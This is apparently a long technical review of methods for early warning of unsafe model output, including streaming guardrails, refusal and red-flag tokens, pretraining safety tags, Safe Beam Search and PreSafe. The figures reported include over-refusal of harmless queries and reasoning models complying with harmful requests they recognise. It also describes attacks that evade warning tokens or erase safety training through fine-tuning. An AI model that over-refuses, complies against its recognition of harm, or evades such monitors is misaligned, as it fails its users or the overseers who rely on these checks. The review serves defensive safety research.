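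Yang and Klein had advantages that developers of safety flags lack. They sampled ten million training texts from the model they wanted to control, so the outcomes occurred in their natural proportions, and they could check metre and rhyme with fixed rules. A safety dataset is much smaller and often contains far more harmful responses than a model would normally produce. If half of the training responses beginning with "Broken" are harmful, the classifier will learn a risk of 0.5 for that word, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. Longer prefixes usually occur only once, so the classifier can average only over prefixes it treats as similar. Kavumba and colleagues name Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as a safety system that learned from copied final labels. Their objection to such labels is strongest for small or artificially balanced datasets.

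### Boundary labels in Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the best-documented use of boundary labels. The team started with responses labelled unsafe or controversial and looked for the point where each first became so. For each token, they had several language models continue the text up to that point. A token passed the first test if a guardrail model judged at least 85% of the completed texts unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because that threshold agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

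In the second test, a larger model read only the prefix and judged whether it was unsafe as it stood. The model was told not to predict what would follow. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary. Every later token received the response's label, and every earlier token was labeled safe.

The team added the second test because rollouts "may overestimate the risk of certain tokens". A model may go on to write something harmful whatever the last token was, in which case most rollouts are unsafe even though the prefix is harmless. This is an error when the goal is to find where unsafe text begins, but a developer who wants early warning needs to know that harm is likely to follow. The labelling procedure computes a rough future-risk score for each token, then discards it wherever the text is still harmless.

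The resulting monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, usually flags a response where it becomes unsafe, as it was trained to. People rarely agreed on the exact token at which a response became unsafe, so the team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence instead, and kept 813 responses on which the annotators agreed. In 86% of these, the monitor's first flag fell inside the marked sentence. As De Negri and colleagues point out, this measure doesn't count an earlier alarm as a success.

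A developer can also move the boundary back by a fixed distance, as De Negri and colleagues did with their 256-token window for repetition loops. On Apertus, starting the positive labels 256 tokens before the loop, rather than at its onset, raised the early-warning rate from 54% to 66%. Labels that rose gradually towards the onset gave rates of 50% to 64%. The target therefore affects when a monitor goes off. But a fixed window still depends on hindsight, because it labels every token shortly before a failure as positive, including those from which the model would usually have continued safely.

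### StreamGuard and the meaning of "on time"

Kavumba and colleagues trained their guardrail, StreamGuard, to predict the future-risk score directly. They took prompts and responses from four public safety datasets and cut the responses into prefixes. Four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B) each completed every selected prefix four times, giving 16 rollouts per prefix. A Qwen3Guard model scored each completed text between 0 and 1, and the average score for each prefix became its training target.

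The loss is cross-entropy with a fractional target. If *v̂* is the rollout average and *V* is StreamGuard's prediction, the loss on one prefix is

−*v̂* log *V* − (1 − *v̂*) log(1 − *V*).

For a target of 0.81, the loss is lowest at *V* = 0.81, but it is still about 0.48 there because no forecast can remove the uncertainty about how the response ends. At the last token, nothing is left to forecast, so the target is the dataset's own label. The developers also tried labelling only the first token and every eighth one after it, which worked about as well and required far fewer labels.

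They compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses, using models with 8 billion parameters.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard caught more of the unsafe responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream without raising more false alarms. It flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless responses that superficially resemble unsafe ones, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%. The forecasting target is therefore at least as good as the boundary label for building a streaming guardrail.

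An alarm counts as "on time" if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so the result doesn't show that StreamGuard warns earlier. Kavumba and colleagues chose that limit because the sentence usually begins with neutral words and nobody had marked exactly where the unsafe content starts. StreamGuard's advantage comes entirely from missing fewer unsafe responses. Among the unsafe responses each monitor caught, about 97% of StreamGuard's alarms and 98% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's were on time. In 91% of the test responses, the first sentence was already unsafe, which leaves almost no room for an early warning after the model has started writing.

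Kavumba and colleagues also argue that their target avoids the work of labeling exact boundaries, though the saving is limited because both methods need rollouts and a judge. A clearer advantage is that their score is attached to a piece of text rather than to a token position, which depends on how each model family splits text into tokens. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on labels made for Llama's tokens, was on time for 92.3% of the responses and missed 3.5%.

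### ProbGuard and models' own estimates

While StreamGuard's developers tested whether its alarms were correct, Huang and colleagues tested whether the risk predicted by their guardrail, ProbGuard, was numerically accurate. ProbGuard reads the request and the first few steps of the response. At each step, it takes the 50 most probable tokens and averages their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model), weighted by probability. The input therefore includes words the model nearly wrote, such as "Sorry" when it was almost as likely as the "Sure" that opened the response.

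The training targets were based on 16 completions of each prefix by the monitored model, each up to 512 tokens long, which a specially trained judge called CalibEval classified as safe or unsafe. Training used prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens, and the main test used 10-token prefixes from three models on three sets of prompts.

The Brier score in this test compares the predicted risk with the share of unsafe rollouts, whereas the usual version compares it with a single outcome. A forecast of 0.5 for a prefix with a true risk of 0.5 would score 0.25 against single outcomes but close to 0 here. The table averages scores over the three prompt sets. The last row shows the worst score a forecaster could get by answering 50% every time.

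| Forecast after ten tokens | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.162 | 0.223 | 0.040 |
| Model's stated risk | 0.206 | 0.268 | 0.074 |
| P(True) | 0.273 | 0.312 | 0.244 |
| Always 50% | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 |

The two rows of self-assessment bear most directly on self-flagging. For the stated risk, the model gives its estimate in words. P(True) instead uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether a claim holds, in this case a claim about safety. P(True) doesn't force the model to pick a number, but it did worse than the stated risk. In seven of the nine combinations of model and prompt set, its Brier score was above 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Averaged over all nine combinations, the stated risk came fifth among the 13 methods that Huang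 and colleagues compared with ProbGuard, ahead of several guardrails built for judging safety, but its error was still about six times ProbGuard's. Nobody had trained these models to estimate their own risk, so the figures are a baseline that a trained flag should beat.

ProbGuard outperformed the other guardrails partly because it trained on rollout scores from CalibEval, the same kind of scores used in the test. The other guardrails had learned different definitions of harm, and most were built to judge existing text. To separate the effect of the target from that of the input, one comparison trained the same kind of model on the same targets but gave it only the tokens, without the probability distributions. Its Brier score for Qwen3-8B on one prompt set was 0.016, against 0.014 for ProbGuard and 0.115 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Most of the improvement there therefore came from training on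 matching rollout targets, and the probabilities added little. The probabilities helped somewhat more when a guardrail trained on Qwen made forecasts for Llama, lowering the score from 0.029 to 0.023.

Lengthening the prefix from 5 tokens to 20 also helped only slightly, reducing the Brier score from 0.0174 to 0.0157. Most of the information ProbGuard uses must be in the request and the first few words, and its results don't show how well it would forecast harm that begins after several harmless sentences.

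To check whether 16 rollouts were enough, Huang and colleagues compared smaller samples with estimates from 128 rollouts. The typical gap was 0.10 with 8 rollouts, 0.07 with 16 and 0.05 with 32. With 16, 3.6% of the prefixes fell on the opposite side of the safe/unsafe threshold from their 128-rollout estimates. Doubling to 32 reduced this only to 2.8%, so 16 is a sensible compromise for training. The noise matters more for testing. A typical gap of 0.07 contributes about 0.005 to the Brier score, over a third of ProbGuard's 0.014 on the same model and prompts, so some of ProbGuard's measured error probably comes from noise in the targets.

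### What the score depends on

More rollouts reduce sampling noise but can't correct a biased judge. Huang and colleagues compared four judges with the annotations in one dataset. Of the responses annotated as safe, CalibEval labeled 5.8% unsafe, compared with 41% for GPT-5, 39% for Gemini 3 Pro and 49% for DeepSeek-R1. These disagreements must come partly from stricter standards and partly from mistakes.

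These differences matter most for low-risk prefixes. If a judge correctly flags a share *s* of harmful endings and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, a prefix with true risk *C* gets a measured score of *sC* + *f*(1 − *C*). If the true risk is 0.06 by the dataset's standard, the measured score would be about 0.11 with CalibEval's error rates and about 0.45 with GPT-5's. This assumes that the judges make errors at the same rates on rollouts as on the dataset, which nobody has checked, but it shows how changing the judge could make an ignorable prefix look alarming. A developer therefore has to choose the judge and the threshold together.

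The choice of models that generate the rollouts also affects the results. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B for StreamGuard's rollouts, 93.8% of its interventions were on time. With only Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was 85.9%. A mixture of four models gave 92.6% and better overall accuracy, and it is a sensible choice for a guardrail that has to monitor many models. But the mixture's risk score is an average over the four models and may not be right for any of them. The Llama and Qwen models tested on HarmEval, for instance, gave harmful answers at very different rates. A model that flags its own risk needs to be trained on its own rollouts, generated at the sampling settings it will run with.

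How the rollout scores are combined also changes the target. StreamGuard normally averages the 16 scores. Taking the highest instead raised on-time interventions to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on the deceptive-looking harmless responses from 4.5% to 6.8%. Taking the lowest cut on-time interventions to 82.5%. Using the maximum changes the target to whether a harmful ending is possible at all, which would be true of almost any prefix given enough rollouts.

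Both training sets also leave out cases like the sleeping tablets, where a worried son asks about his mother's sleep. Kavumba and colleagues generated rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their data came from such prompts. ProbGuard's 3,000 training prompts were all harmful. Little in this training would lead a guardrail to give a high score to an answer that goes wrong by mistake. The definition of the score doesn't require this restriction. Developers could generate rollouts for ordinary medical questions too, but they would need many more of them to find the rare harmful endings. They would also need a judge that knows which drugs are dangerous together.

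### When the flag changes the outcome

Stopping flagged responses can also make later training targets wrong, though this is an inference that no experiment described here has tested. The score predicts how a response will end if the model continues, but the purpose of a flag is to let someone stop it. Suppose 100 prefixes each have a score of 0.81 and the operator's software stops all of them. None ends in harm, so the forecasts look badly wrong in the operator's records. If the developer then retrains on those records, the same prefixes get a target of 0, the new version stops flagging them, and about 81 of the next 100 end in harm. A hospital would have the same problem if it treated every patient flagged by its sepsis alarm and then counted those who stayed well as false alarms.

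With a separate guardrail, the developer can simply generate the rollouts with the guardrail switched off, so the target remains the risk of continuing without intervention. StreamGuard and ProbGuard both learned from such rollouts.

When a model writes its own warning token, the token may make the rest of the response more cautious, or less. Rollouts that include the token therefore measure the risk after a warning, while an operator deciding whether to step in needs to know the risk without one, which requires rollouts that leave the token out. Training the model to flag also changes its weights and how its responses are likely to end, so rollouts from before the training describe a slightly different model. To check whether the old scores still hold, the developer would have to block the warning token and generate new rollouts from the trained model.

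## How is a model trained to emit a warning token?

Chatbots learn to refuse from training examples in which an elaborate apology follows a harmful request. An early post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, suggested putting a fixed special sequence before every such apology. The operator's software would remove the sequence before the user saw the reply, and would never let a user type it.

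The main reason for training the model to refuse with a fixed sequence of tokens was that an operator could then compute the probability of a refusal instead of sampling a response. An apology can be worded in countless ways, and adding up all their probabilities is impractical. The probability of a fixed sequence is just the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which software can compute before the model generates any text. If a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, an operator who only samples responses will give out the harmful answer about once in a hundred attempts, and a user who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting it. If the operator computes the probability instead, it is 0.99 on every attempt, so the operator can refuse them all.

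The post listed other uses. Software could record requests for which the probability was high but the model answered anyway. Testers could block the sequence to see what the model would do without its refusals. Two sequences could also be used, one for merely offensive requests and one for requests that could cause serious harm, with a refusal if the probability of the first passed 50% or that of the second passed 1%. If these probabilities are well calibrated, a 1% threshold makes sense when a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal.

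Anyone who controls the software can block the sequence and switch off the refusals that depend on it. The post's remedy was to train the model to refuse some requests even without the sequence. The sequence's probability would then be a lower bound on the probability of a refusal.

### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, tested much the same idea. They added two tokens to the vocabulary of Llama-3 8B, one meaning "refuse" and one meaning "respond". They put the matching token at the start of every training response, then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model learned to predict the right token from the request and then write a response that matched it.

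At run time, the operator chooses a threshold *T*, which can be changed without retraining the model. The software inserts the refuse token if its probability is above *T*, and the model continues from there. Jain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the refuse token appears and the model explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high one, the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

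The main test used CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should refuse for various reasons. Its test set has 1,000 queries to refuse and 379 similar queries to answer, which are harmless or answerable. Jain and colleagues call the second kind contrast data. They trained models on ordinary chat data plus about 10,000 refusals, with or without about 1,000 contrast examples, and let the models sample the tokens normally.

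| Added training data | Refusal token | Contrast queries wrongly refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.3% | 0.644 |
| Refusals | No | 31.8% | 0.900 |
| Refusals | Yes | 32.9% | 0.914 |
| Refusals and contrast examples | No | 18.2% | 0.918 |
| Refusals and contrast examples | Yes | 13.3% | 0.940 |

The contrast examples did most to prevent wrong refusals. With them, the token reduced wrong refusals from about 69 to about 50 of the 379 queries that didn't call for a refusal, but it slightly increased them when the contrast examples were left out. The F1 scores are less informative because most of the 1,379 test queries call for a refusal, so a model that refused every query would score 0.84.

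The token made almost no difference for harmful requests. The model trained with contrast examples refused 99.2% of CoCoNot's unsafe requests without the token and 99.5% with it. The improvement came from the other categories, such as incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person.

Contrast examples also kept a model from refusing unrelated questions. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues taught a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. When they trained it on refusals alone, it also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding one answerable question about a dated event for each refusal example prevented this.

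Using a separate refusal token for each of CoCoNot's five categories gave finer control over refusals than using a single one. With a single token, setting the threshold at 0.1 made the model refuse more of the queries it should refuse, but wrong refusals of contrast queries rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. With category tokens, Jain and colleagues could apply the 0.1 threshold only to the two categories where the model refused too rarely. Correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% in one and from 86% to 94% in the other, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. They chose the thresholds using the same queries on which they measured these gains, so the gains would probably be smaller on new queries.

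The response doesn't always match the token. A judge model classed the response as a refusal in 1,019 of the 1,048 cases where the model produced the refuse token, and in 46 of the 323 cases (one in seven) where it produced the respond token. Some of the mismatches were reasonable. For example, when asked for its personal opinion on climate change, the model produced the refuse token, said that it had no opinions, and then summarised the science.

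The token's probability is only roughly calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.12 when predicting the token and 0.27 when predicting whether the response was a refusal. Dividing the model's scores by two before the softmax reduced these errors to 0.11 and 0.23. Operators should therefore choose the threshold by testing.

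As an early warning, the refusal token has two limits. It indicates only that the model is about to refuse, so it can't flag harm in an answer the model is willing to give. It can also appear only before the first word. The question about the mother's sleeping tablets is ordinary, so the model would start with the respond token, and this method would give no warning when the answer turned to doubling up on sedatives. Other researchers have used a similar token to mean "I don't know", which raises different problems because the model has to judge its own knowledge.

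### Red flag tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models to produce a warning token, which they call a red flag token, anywhere in a response when the text is harmful or about to become so. Their training data includes harmful requests with harmful responses, and the training program inserts the token at a random position in each of these responses. A setting called the minimum offset fixes the earliest position allowed. It was 0 for two of their models and 16 for the third, Mistral, so Mistral's training didn't call for a flag within the first 16 tokens.

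With random insertion, developers don't have to mark where the harm begins, but the token often lands in a harmless opening. Training in effect applies the final label to this earlier text, so it needs enough harmless responses with similar openings.

The loss has three terms, and all three models used the same weights:

*L* = 3 · *L*(flag) + 1 · *L*(after) + 8 · *L*(harmless).

*L*(flag) is the cross-entropy for the warning token at the positions where the model should emit it. *L*(after) is a KL divergence between the trained model and the original model on the text after the token. Only the trained model has the token in its prefix. *L*(harmless) is a KL divergence that keeps the trained model close to the original on harmless conversations.

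To illustrate the first term, suppose a user asks for a letter from a bank's fraud team without saying what it is for, and the training response is the fraudulent letter to the pensioner. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Text so far | Token's probability before training | Loss | Token's probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear" | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
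| "Dear Mrs Ellis, to stop a payment from your account" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The same, then "I need the number on your card" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss falls from 3.53 to 2.41. Cross-entropy raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability, so the increase is largest after "Dear". But genuine letters from banks also begin with "Dear", and there *L*(harmless) lowers the probability again, because the original model never produced the token. A sentence about stopping a payment is more common in fraudulent letters, so *L*(harmless) lowers the probability less after it, and the probability can rise before the request for the card number.

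By the same reasoning, training could go wrong if a certain kind of request appears only with harmful responses. The model can then reduce its loss by emitting the token as soon as it has read the request. The warning would come early, but it would also appear when the model was about to refuse. To avoid this, the harmless data needs to include safe answers to dangerous-looking requests, much as refusal tokens needed contrast examples.

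*L*(after) makes the red flag different from a refusal token. The model refuses after a refusal token, so a mistaken one deprives the user of an answer. After a red flag, the model should continue as it would have without it, so a false flag does almost no harm if the software hides and ignores it. If the token has little effect on what follows, rollouts with and without it should also get about the same future-risk score.

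Xhonneux and colleagues tested the method on three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5 and an instruction-tuned Mistral), using 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Their thresholds of 0.001 to 0.01 may be so low partly because the loss term that penalizes the token on harmless text has the largest weight.

They also trained a fixed-position baseline, which could produce its token only at the start of the response, as in the work of Jain and colleagues. It was clearly worse at detecting harm. The red flag still worked when an attacker had reworded the request or had written the start of the harmful answer for the model. In the second case, the baseline can no longer produce its token because the response has already begun, but a model trained with the red flag can still produce it in response to the text.

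The latest version of the paper adds several experiments. The token worked in long conversations, even though the training used only single exchanges. It also worked in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Japanese for Llama. Just a few examples in the prompt taught the model to stop and reflect after producing the token, then either change course or withdraw a false alarm. This last experiment deliberately drops the rule that the text after the token should stay the same.

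Fine-tuning by a later user can erase safety training. In another experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues stored the effect of their training in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can add to a model or remove from it. Adding the adapter again after harmful fine-tuning restored much of the protection but made the model somewhat less useful. This method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps control of the weights.

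The method works less well against attackers with full access to the model's weights, who can search for inputs that produce the harmful text without the token. The trained models resisted this better than the originals, but Xhonneux and colleagues don't consider the protection strong. They also note that the method has many settings to tune and that they had only one graphics processor for each training run.

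### Reading the probability and sampling the token

A threshold of 0.001 may look too low to mean much, but it shows why the operator should read the probability and not wait for the token to appear. Suppose the token has a probability of exactly 0.001 at every step of a 500-token harmful response. The chance that the model produces it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The flag would never appear in 61% of such responses, and the model would write 1,000 tokens on average before producing it. Software that reads the flag's probability and uses a threshold of 0.001 would flag all of these responses at the first token.

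Sampling the token also produces false alarms that reading its probability avoids. If the token has a probability of 0.0001 at every position in a harmless 500-token response, it will appear in about 5% of such responses. Reading the probability would flag none of them, because it never comes near the threshold.

Real probabilities vary from token to token, so a brief spike can set off a false alarm. Even one false alarm per thousand tokens would interrupt a large share of long answers, so the operator has to set the threshold using complete harmless responses, as in PREWARN.

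Reading the probability also lets the operator choose whether the flag enters the text. The software can record the flag's probability and then set it to zero before drawing the next token. This keeps the flag out of the prefix, but it also prevents the kind of reflection that Xhonneux and colleagues taught with examples.

### Tags in pretraining

Refusal tokens and red flags are added at the end of training. Some researchers introduce safety tokens earlier, during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes an early version. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line, according to an automatic score for qualities such as toxicity, and then started the model with the "good" token when it generated text. In experiments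 on toxicity and personal information, they also kept the model from generating either token by setting the probability of both to zero. They used these tokens to steer what kind of text the model wrote, not as warnings.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a "potentially unsafe content" tag. They used classifiers to score web text for safety, then inserted the tag at random positions in each unsafe passage, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. Safe text contained no tags. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

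The usual next-token loss is enough to turn the tag's probability into a forecast of unsafe text. Suppose that, given the text so far, the probability that the classifiers marked the passage as unsafe is *C*. The tag comes next in about 5% of positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones, so the best prediction for the tag is about 0.05 × *C*. A tag probability of 0.01 would then correspond to a 20% chance that the passage is unsafe. Because the tags can fall anywhere in an unsafe passage, including a harmless beginning, the model can lower its loss by predicting unsafe text before it appears.

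The recipe may weaken the forecast in long responses, although this is an inference from the training data that Maini and colleagues didn't test. The chance that 100 tokens of unsafe training text contain no tag is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A model that learned the pattern perfectly would therefore treat a long stretch without tags as strong evidence of safety, whatever the text was about. If the software prevents the model from writing the tag, every response will be untagged. Red flag training avoids this problem because it trains the model to emit the token after text that doesn't yet contain one.

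### Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues use the tag's probability to choose between possible continuations. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial responses, called beams, extends each with its most probable next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a check of the tag:

1. Extend each of the *k* beams with its *N* most probable next tokens.
2. For each of the *kN* candidates, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
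3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the *k* most probable of the rest and repeat.

In this invented example with two beams, the sedative answer could continue in four ways.

| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She can also take" | 0.18 | 0.012 | Discarded |
| "Her pharmacist can advise" | 0.10 | 0.0005 | Kept |
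| "She can also ask" | 0.09 | 0.001 | Kept |
| "Her pharmacist can suggest" | 0.06 | 0.002 | Discarded |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "She can also take", the most probable candidate. The safe version drops it while the text is still harmless. But it always discards half of the candidates, even when all of them are safe, as with "Her pharmacist can suggest", and keeps the rest even when all of them are dangerous. The method steers the model without issuing a warning, so nobody learns that a response came close to being harmful. It is also slow, because the model has to process *kN* texts at each step, while ordinary beam search processes only *k*.

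Maini and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model went along with. After instruction tuning that included safety examples, every model scored close to zero, whether or not its pretraining had included safety measures. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. The attack success rate rose to 38.8% for the model pretrained on raw web data and to 8.4% for the model with all the safety measures, including Safe Beam Search.

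The tag accounted for only part of the difference. Maini and colleagues had also rewritten harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and had added examples of refusals and moral lessons. These changes brought the rate down to 20.0%, and the tag and the search together account for the rest of the reduction. Removing harmful text without replacing it raised the rate to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having learned how to respond to such material. The same problem would apply to a warning token, since a model can't learn to flag material it has never seen.

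After the mathematics training, the success rate was about 30% when the tag was added only at the instruction-tuning stage, compared with about 8% when it had been present from pretraining. Maini and colleagues conclude that warning tokens added late are fragile, including refusal tokens and red flags. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the tag late, because the late-tag model started from standard pretraining and seems to have lacked the rewritten data too. They also tested only their own tag, not the three-part loss for red flags or an adapter that a developer can put back after fine-tuning. Still, the result is a good reason to retest any warning token after further training, even on harmless material.

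On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the safety-trained models did about as well as those trained on raw web data. The evidence on harmless requests that sound dangerous is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in refusals in one part of their paper and no adverse effect in another.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety measures began. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and the rewritten data at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%, with only safe text before that. With Safe Beam Search, starting from the beginning gave the safest responses. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before and after instruction tuning.

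Safe Beam Search benefits from an early start, which is consistent with its need for an accurate tag probability. However, models that started earlier also saw more tagged text, so the benefit may come from the amount of training on tagged text rather than its timing. Sam and colleagues found that linear probes could separate safe from harmful text more easily in these models, especially when the training had included tags. Starting early did not visibly reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% for the model that started immediately and 35.6% for the one that started at 60%.

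The tag also served as an alarm. If the model produced it during Safe Beam Search, the response ended there, and an operator could replace it with a standard refusal. This alarm relies on sampling the tag rather than reading its probability. A tag that appears in 5% of positions in unsafe text has a probability of at most about 0.05 at any one step, so the model can take a while to produce it even when the text is plainly harmful.

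The newest work in this line replaces the single tag with many features and keeps them out of the text. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a three-billion-parameter model with a separate channel that specifies which of 844 features of meaning the next stretch of text should or should not have. The model can read the channel while it writes, but nothing in the text can alter it. This prevents users from influencing the model by inserting a token, which is possible when tokens are part of the text.

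The same model has an output that predicts which features will be active in the next segment of roughly 256 tokens. Ideally, this output would equal the probability that each feature appears in that segment, given everything so far. That is close to a short-horizon score of future risk, computed before the model writes the segment. Castillo and colleagues use the predictions to guide the model's writing, and their tests measure how well people can steer it and how well it resists interference. Using the output as an alarm would require features that correspond to harm and a test of how often the predictions come true.

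### What each method asks of the operator

| | When the flag can go off | Cost | Who has to see the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | Once, before the first word | No loss on standard tests, but a mistaken token costs the user an answer | Software that applies the threshold |
| Red flag token | At any point, after the first 16 tokens on Mistral | Small changes to harmless text, and many settings to tune | Software that reads the probability at every step |
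| Harmfulness tag with Safe Beam Search | At every step, to compare candidates | Pretraining from the start, and slower writing | Only the program that chooses between candidates |

For a developer who can't pretrain a model, the red flag is best for early warning because it can respond to a harmful turn in the middle of an answer and its mistakes do little damage. The refusal token is simpler and works well when the request itself reveals the problem. All three depend on how well the model can recognise harm. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes the same limit for detectors that rely on a model's own responses or internal features.

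It is unclear how early any of these flags appear. Xhonneux and colleagues count a harmful prompt as handled if the model refuses or if the token's probability passes the threshold anywhere in the response. Suppose that, of the 159 prompts, a model refuses 100 and flags 50. Its success rate is 94% whether those flags all come on the first token or all come on the 400th, long after a reader could have used the harmful part. The attack success rate for Safe Beam Search doesn't measure timing either, because it records whether the response ended up harmful and not when the search turned it away. Xhonneux and colleagues already have the token's probability at every step, so to measure early warning they would only need to mark where the harmful content begins in each harmful response.

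## Does it help to judge the request before reasoning or answering?

A warning token expresses the model's assessment as a single symbol, but reasoning models have room for a longer assessment in the chain of thought. Developers have put safety checks before the chain of thought, within it, and between it and the answer. If the software hides the reasoning from the user, all three kinds of check can work before the user sees anything harmful.

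As with checks on the answer itself, a later check has more text to judge. Partway through its reasoning about the sleeping tablets, the model may have written that two should be enough, and just before the answer it has a whole plan to inspect. But the reasoning before a late check may also have made a bad answer more likely. A model that has written 500 tokens about how a bank's fraud team writes will most likely write the letter next.

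### What reasoning does to refusals

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with reasoning switched on and off. DeepSeek had trained these models to imitate its reasoning model R1. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. StrongReject is a set of 313 requests that break usual safety policies, and the WildJailbreak requests are also worded to hide their purpose.

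| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused, StrongReject | 70.9% | 3.1% |
| Harmful requests not refused, WildJailbreak | 79.6% | 24.8% |
| Correct on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0% | 19.3% |
| Correct on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.2% | 35.0% |

The model could evidently recognise most of the harmful requests, but it answered them anyway when reasoning was on. Switching reasoning off permanently would be a poor remedy because it lowers the mathematics score.

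The effect varies by model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran the same kind of comparison on four other open models, with harder harmful prompts and a large set of harmless ones. Reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. It left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, and it made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The huge gap in the table therefore probably has much to do with how DeepSeek trained these models.

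### PreSafe: deciding before the first thought

Chen and colleagues' method, PreSafe, trains the model to decide as it would with reasoning off, while keeping its reasoning for requests it accepts:

1. Put a set of requests to a safe teacher and record which ones it refuses. For the main results, the teachers were the 7B model with reasoning off and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.
2. Train a small classifier, built on the older language model BERT, to predict the teacher's decision from the request. It gives each request a refusal probability *p*′, and it can label new requests much faster than the teacher can answer them.
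3. Attach a linear head to the reasoning model. The head averages the model's last-layer activations over the request and converts them into its own refusal probability *p*.
4. Fine-tune the model and the head together, then delete the head and the classifier.

The combined loss is

*L* = *L*(task) + 0.5 · *L*(align).

*L*(task) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on about 8,000 examples, which pair harmless requests with reasoning and an answer, and harmful requests with an immediate refusal. *L*(align) is cross-entropy with a fractional target, like StreamGuard's loss, and pulls the head's probability towards the classifier's. If the classifier gives the bank letter a *p*′ of 0.9 and the head starts at 0.3, *L*(align) is 1.12. It falls to 0.33 when the head reaches 0.9. A linear head can do little by itself, so much of the improvement has to come from changes in the activations it reads, which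 the model also uses to write its response.

PreSafe cut the share of requests that the 7B model failed to refuse from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak. The starting figures differ from those in the table because a different judge model scored the responses. The effect on reasoning was small. The AIME score fell from 50.0% to 46.0%, about one problem in a set of 30, while the scores on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics set MATH-500 rose.

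The safety score counts only refusals as safe. If a user asks for the fraudulent letter and the model instead explains how to recognise one, that harmless reply counts as a failure, while a model that refused everything would get a perfect 0%. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried 500 requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The 7B model refused 4.0% of them before training and 11.4% after, which is a lot for requests that weren't written to sound dangerous.

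The head helped most on disguised requests. Fine-tuning without it brought StrongReject down to 11.2%, but WildJailbreak only to 53.6%. Refusal examples alone seem to be enough only when the harm is obvious.

With the head deleted, the finished model takes no extra compute to run. An operator might prefer to keep the head, because it produces a risk score before the first token and would allow an adjustable threshold like the one for refusal tokens. Chen and colleagues didn't test this use. The head would also learn to judge requests as the teacher does. The teacher would presumably answer the son's question, so the head would learn to score it as low risk.

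### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the main alternative, which is to teach a model the text of a safety policy and train it to reason about that policy before it answers. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. To create the training examples, OpenAI put the relevant part of the policy in front of each request, had a model write its reasoning and answer, and removed the policy. A model fine-tuned on these examples has to recall the policy to reproduce the reasoning. OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that had access to the policy.

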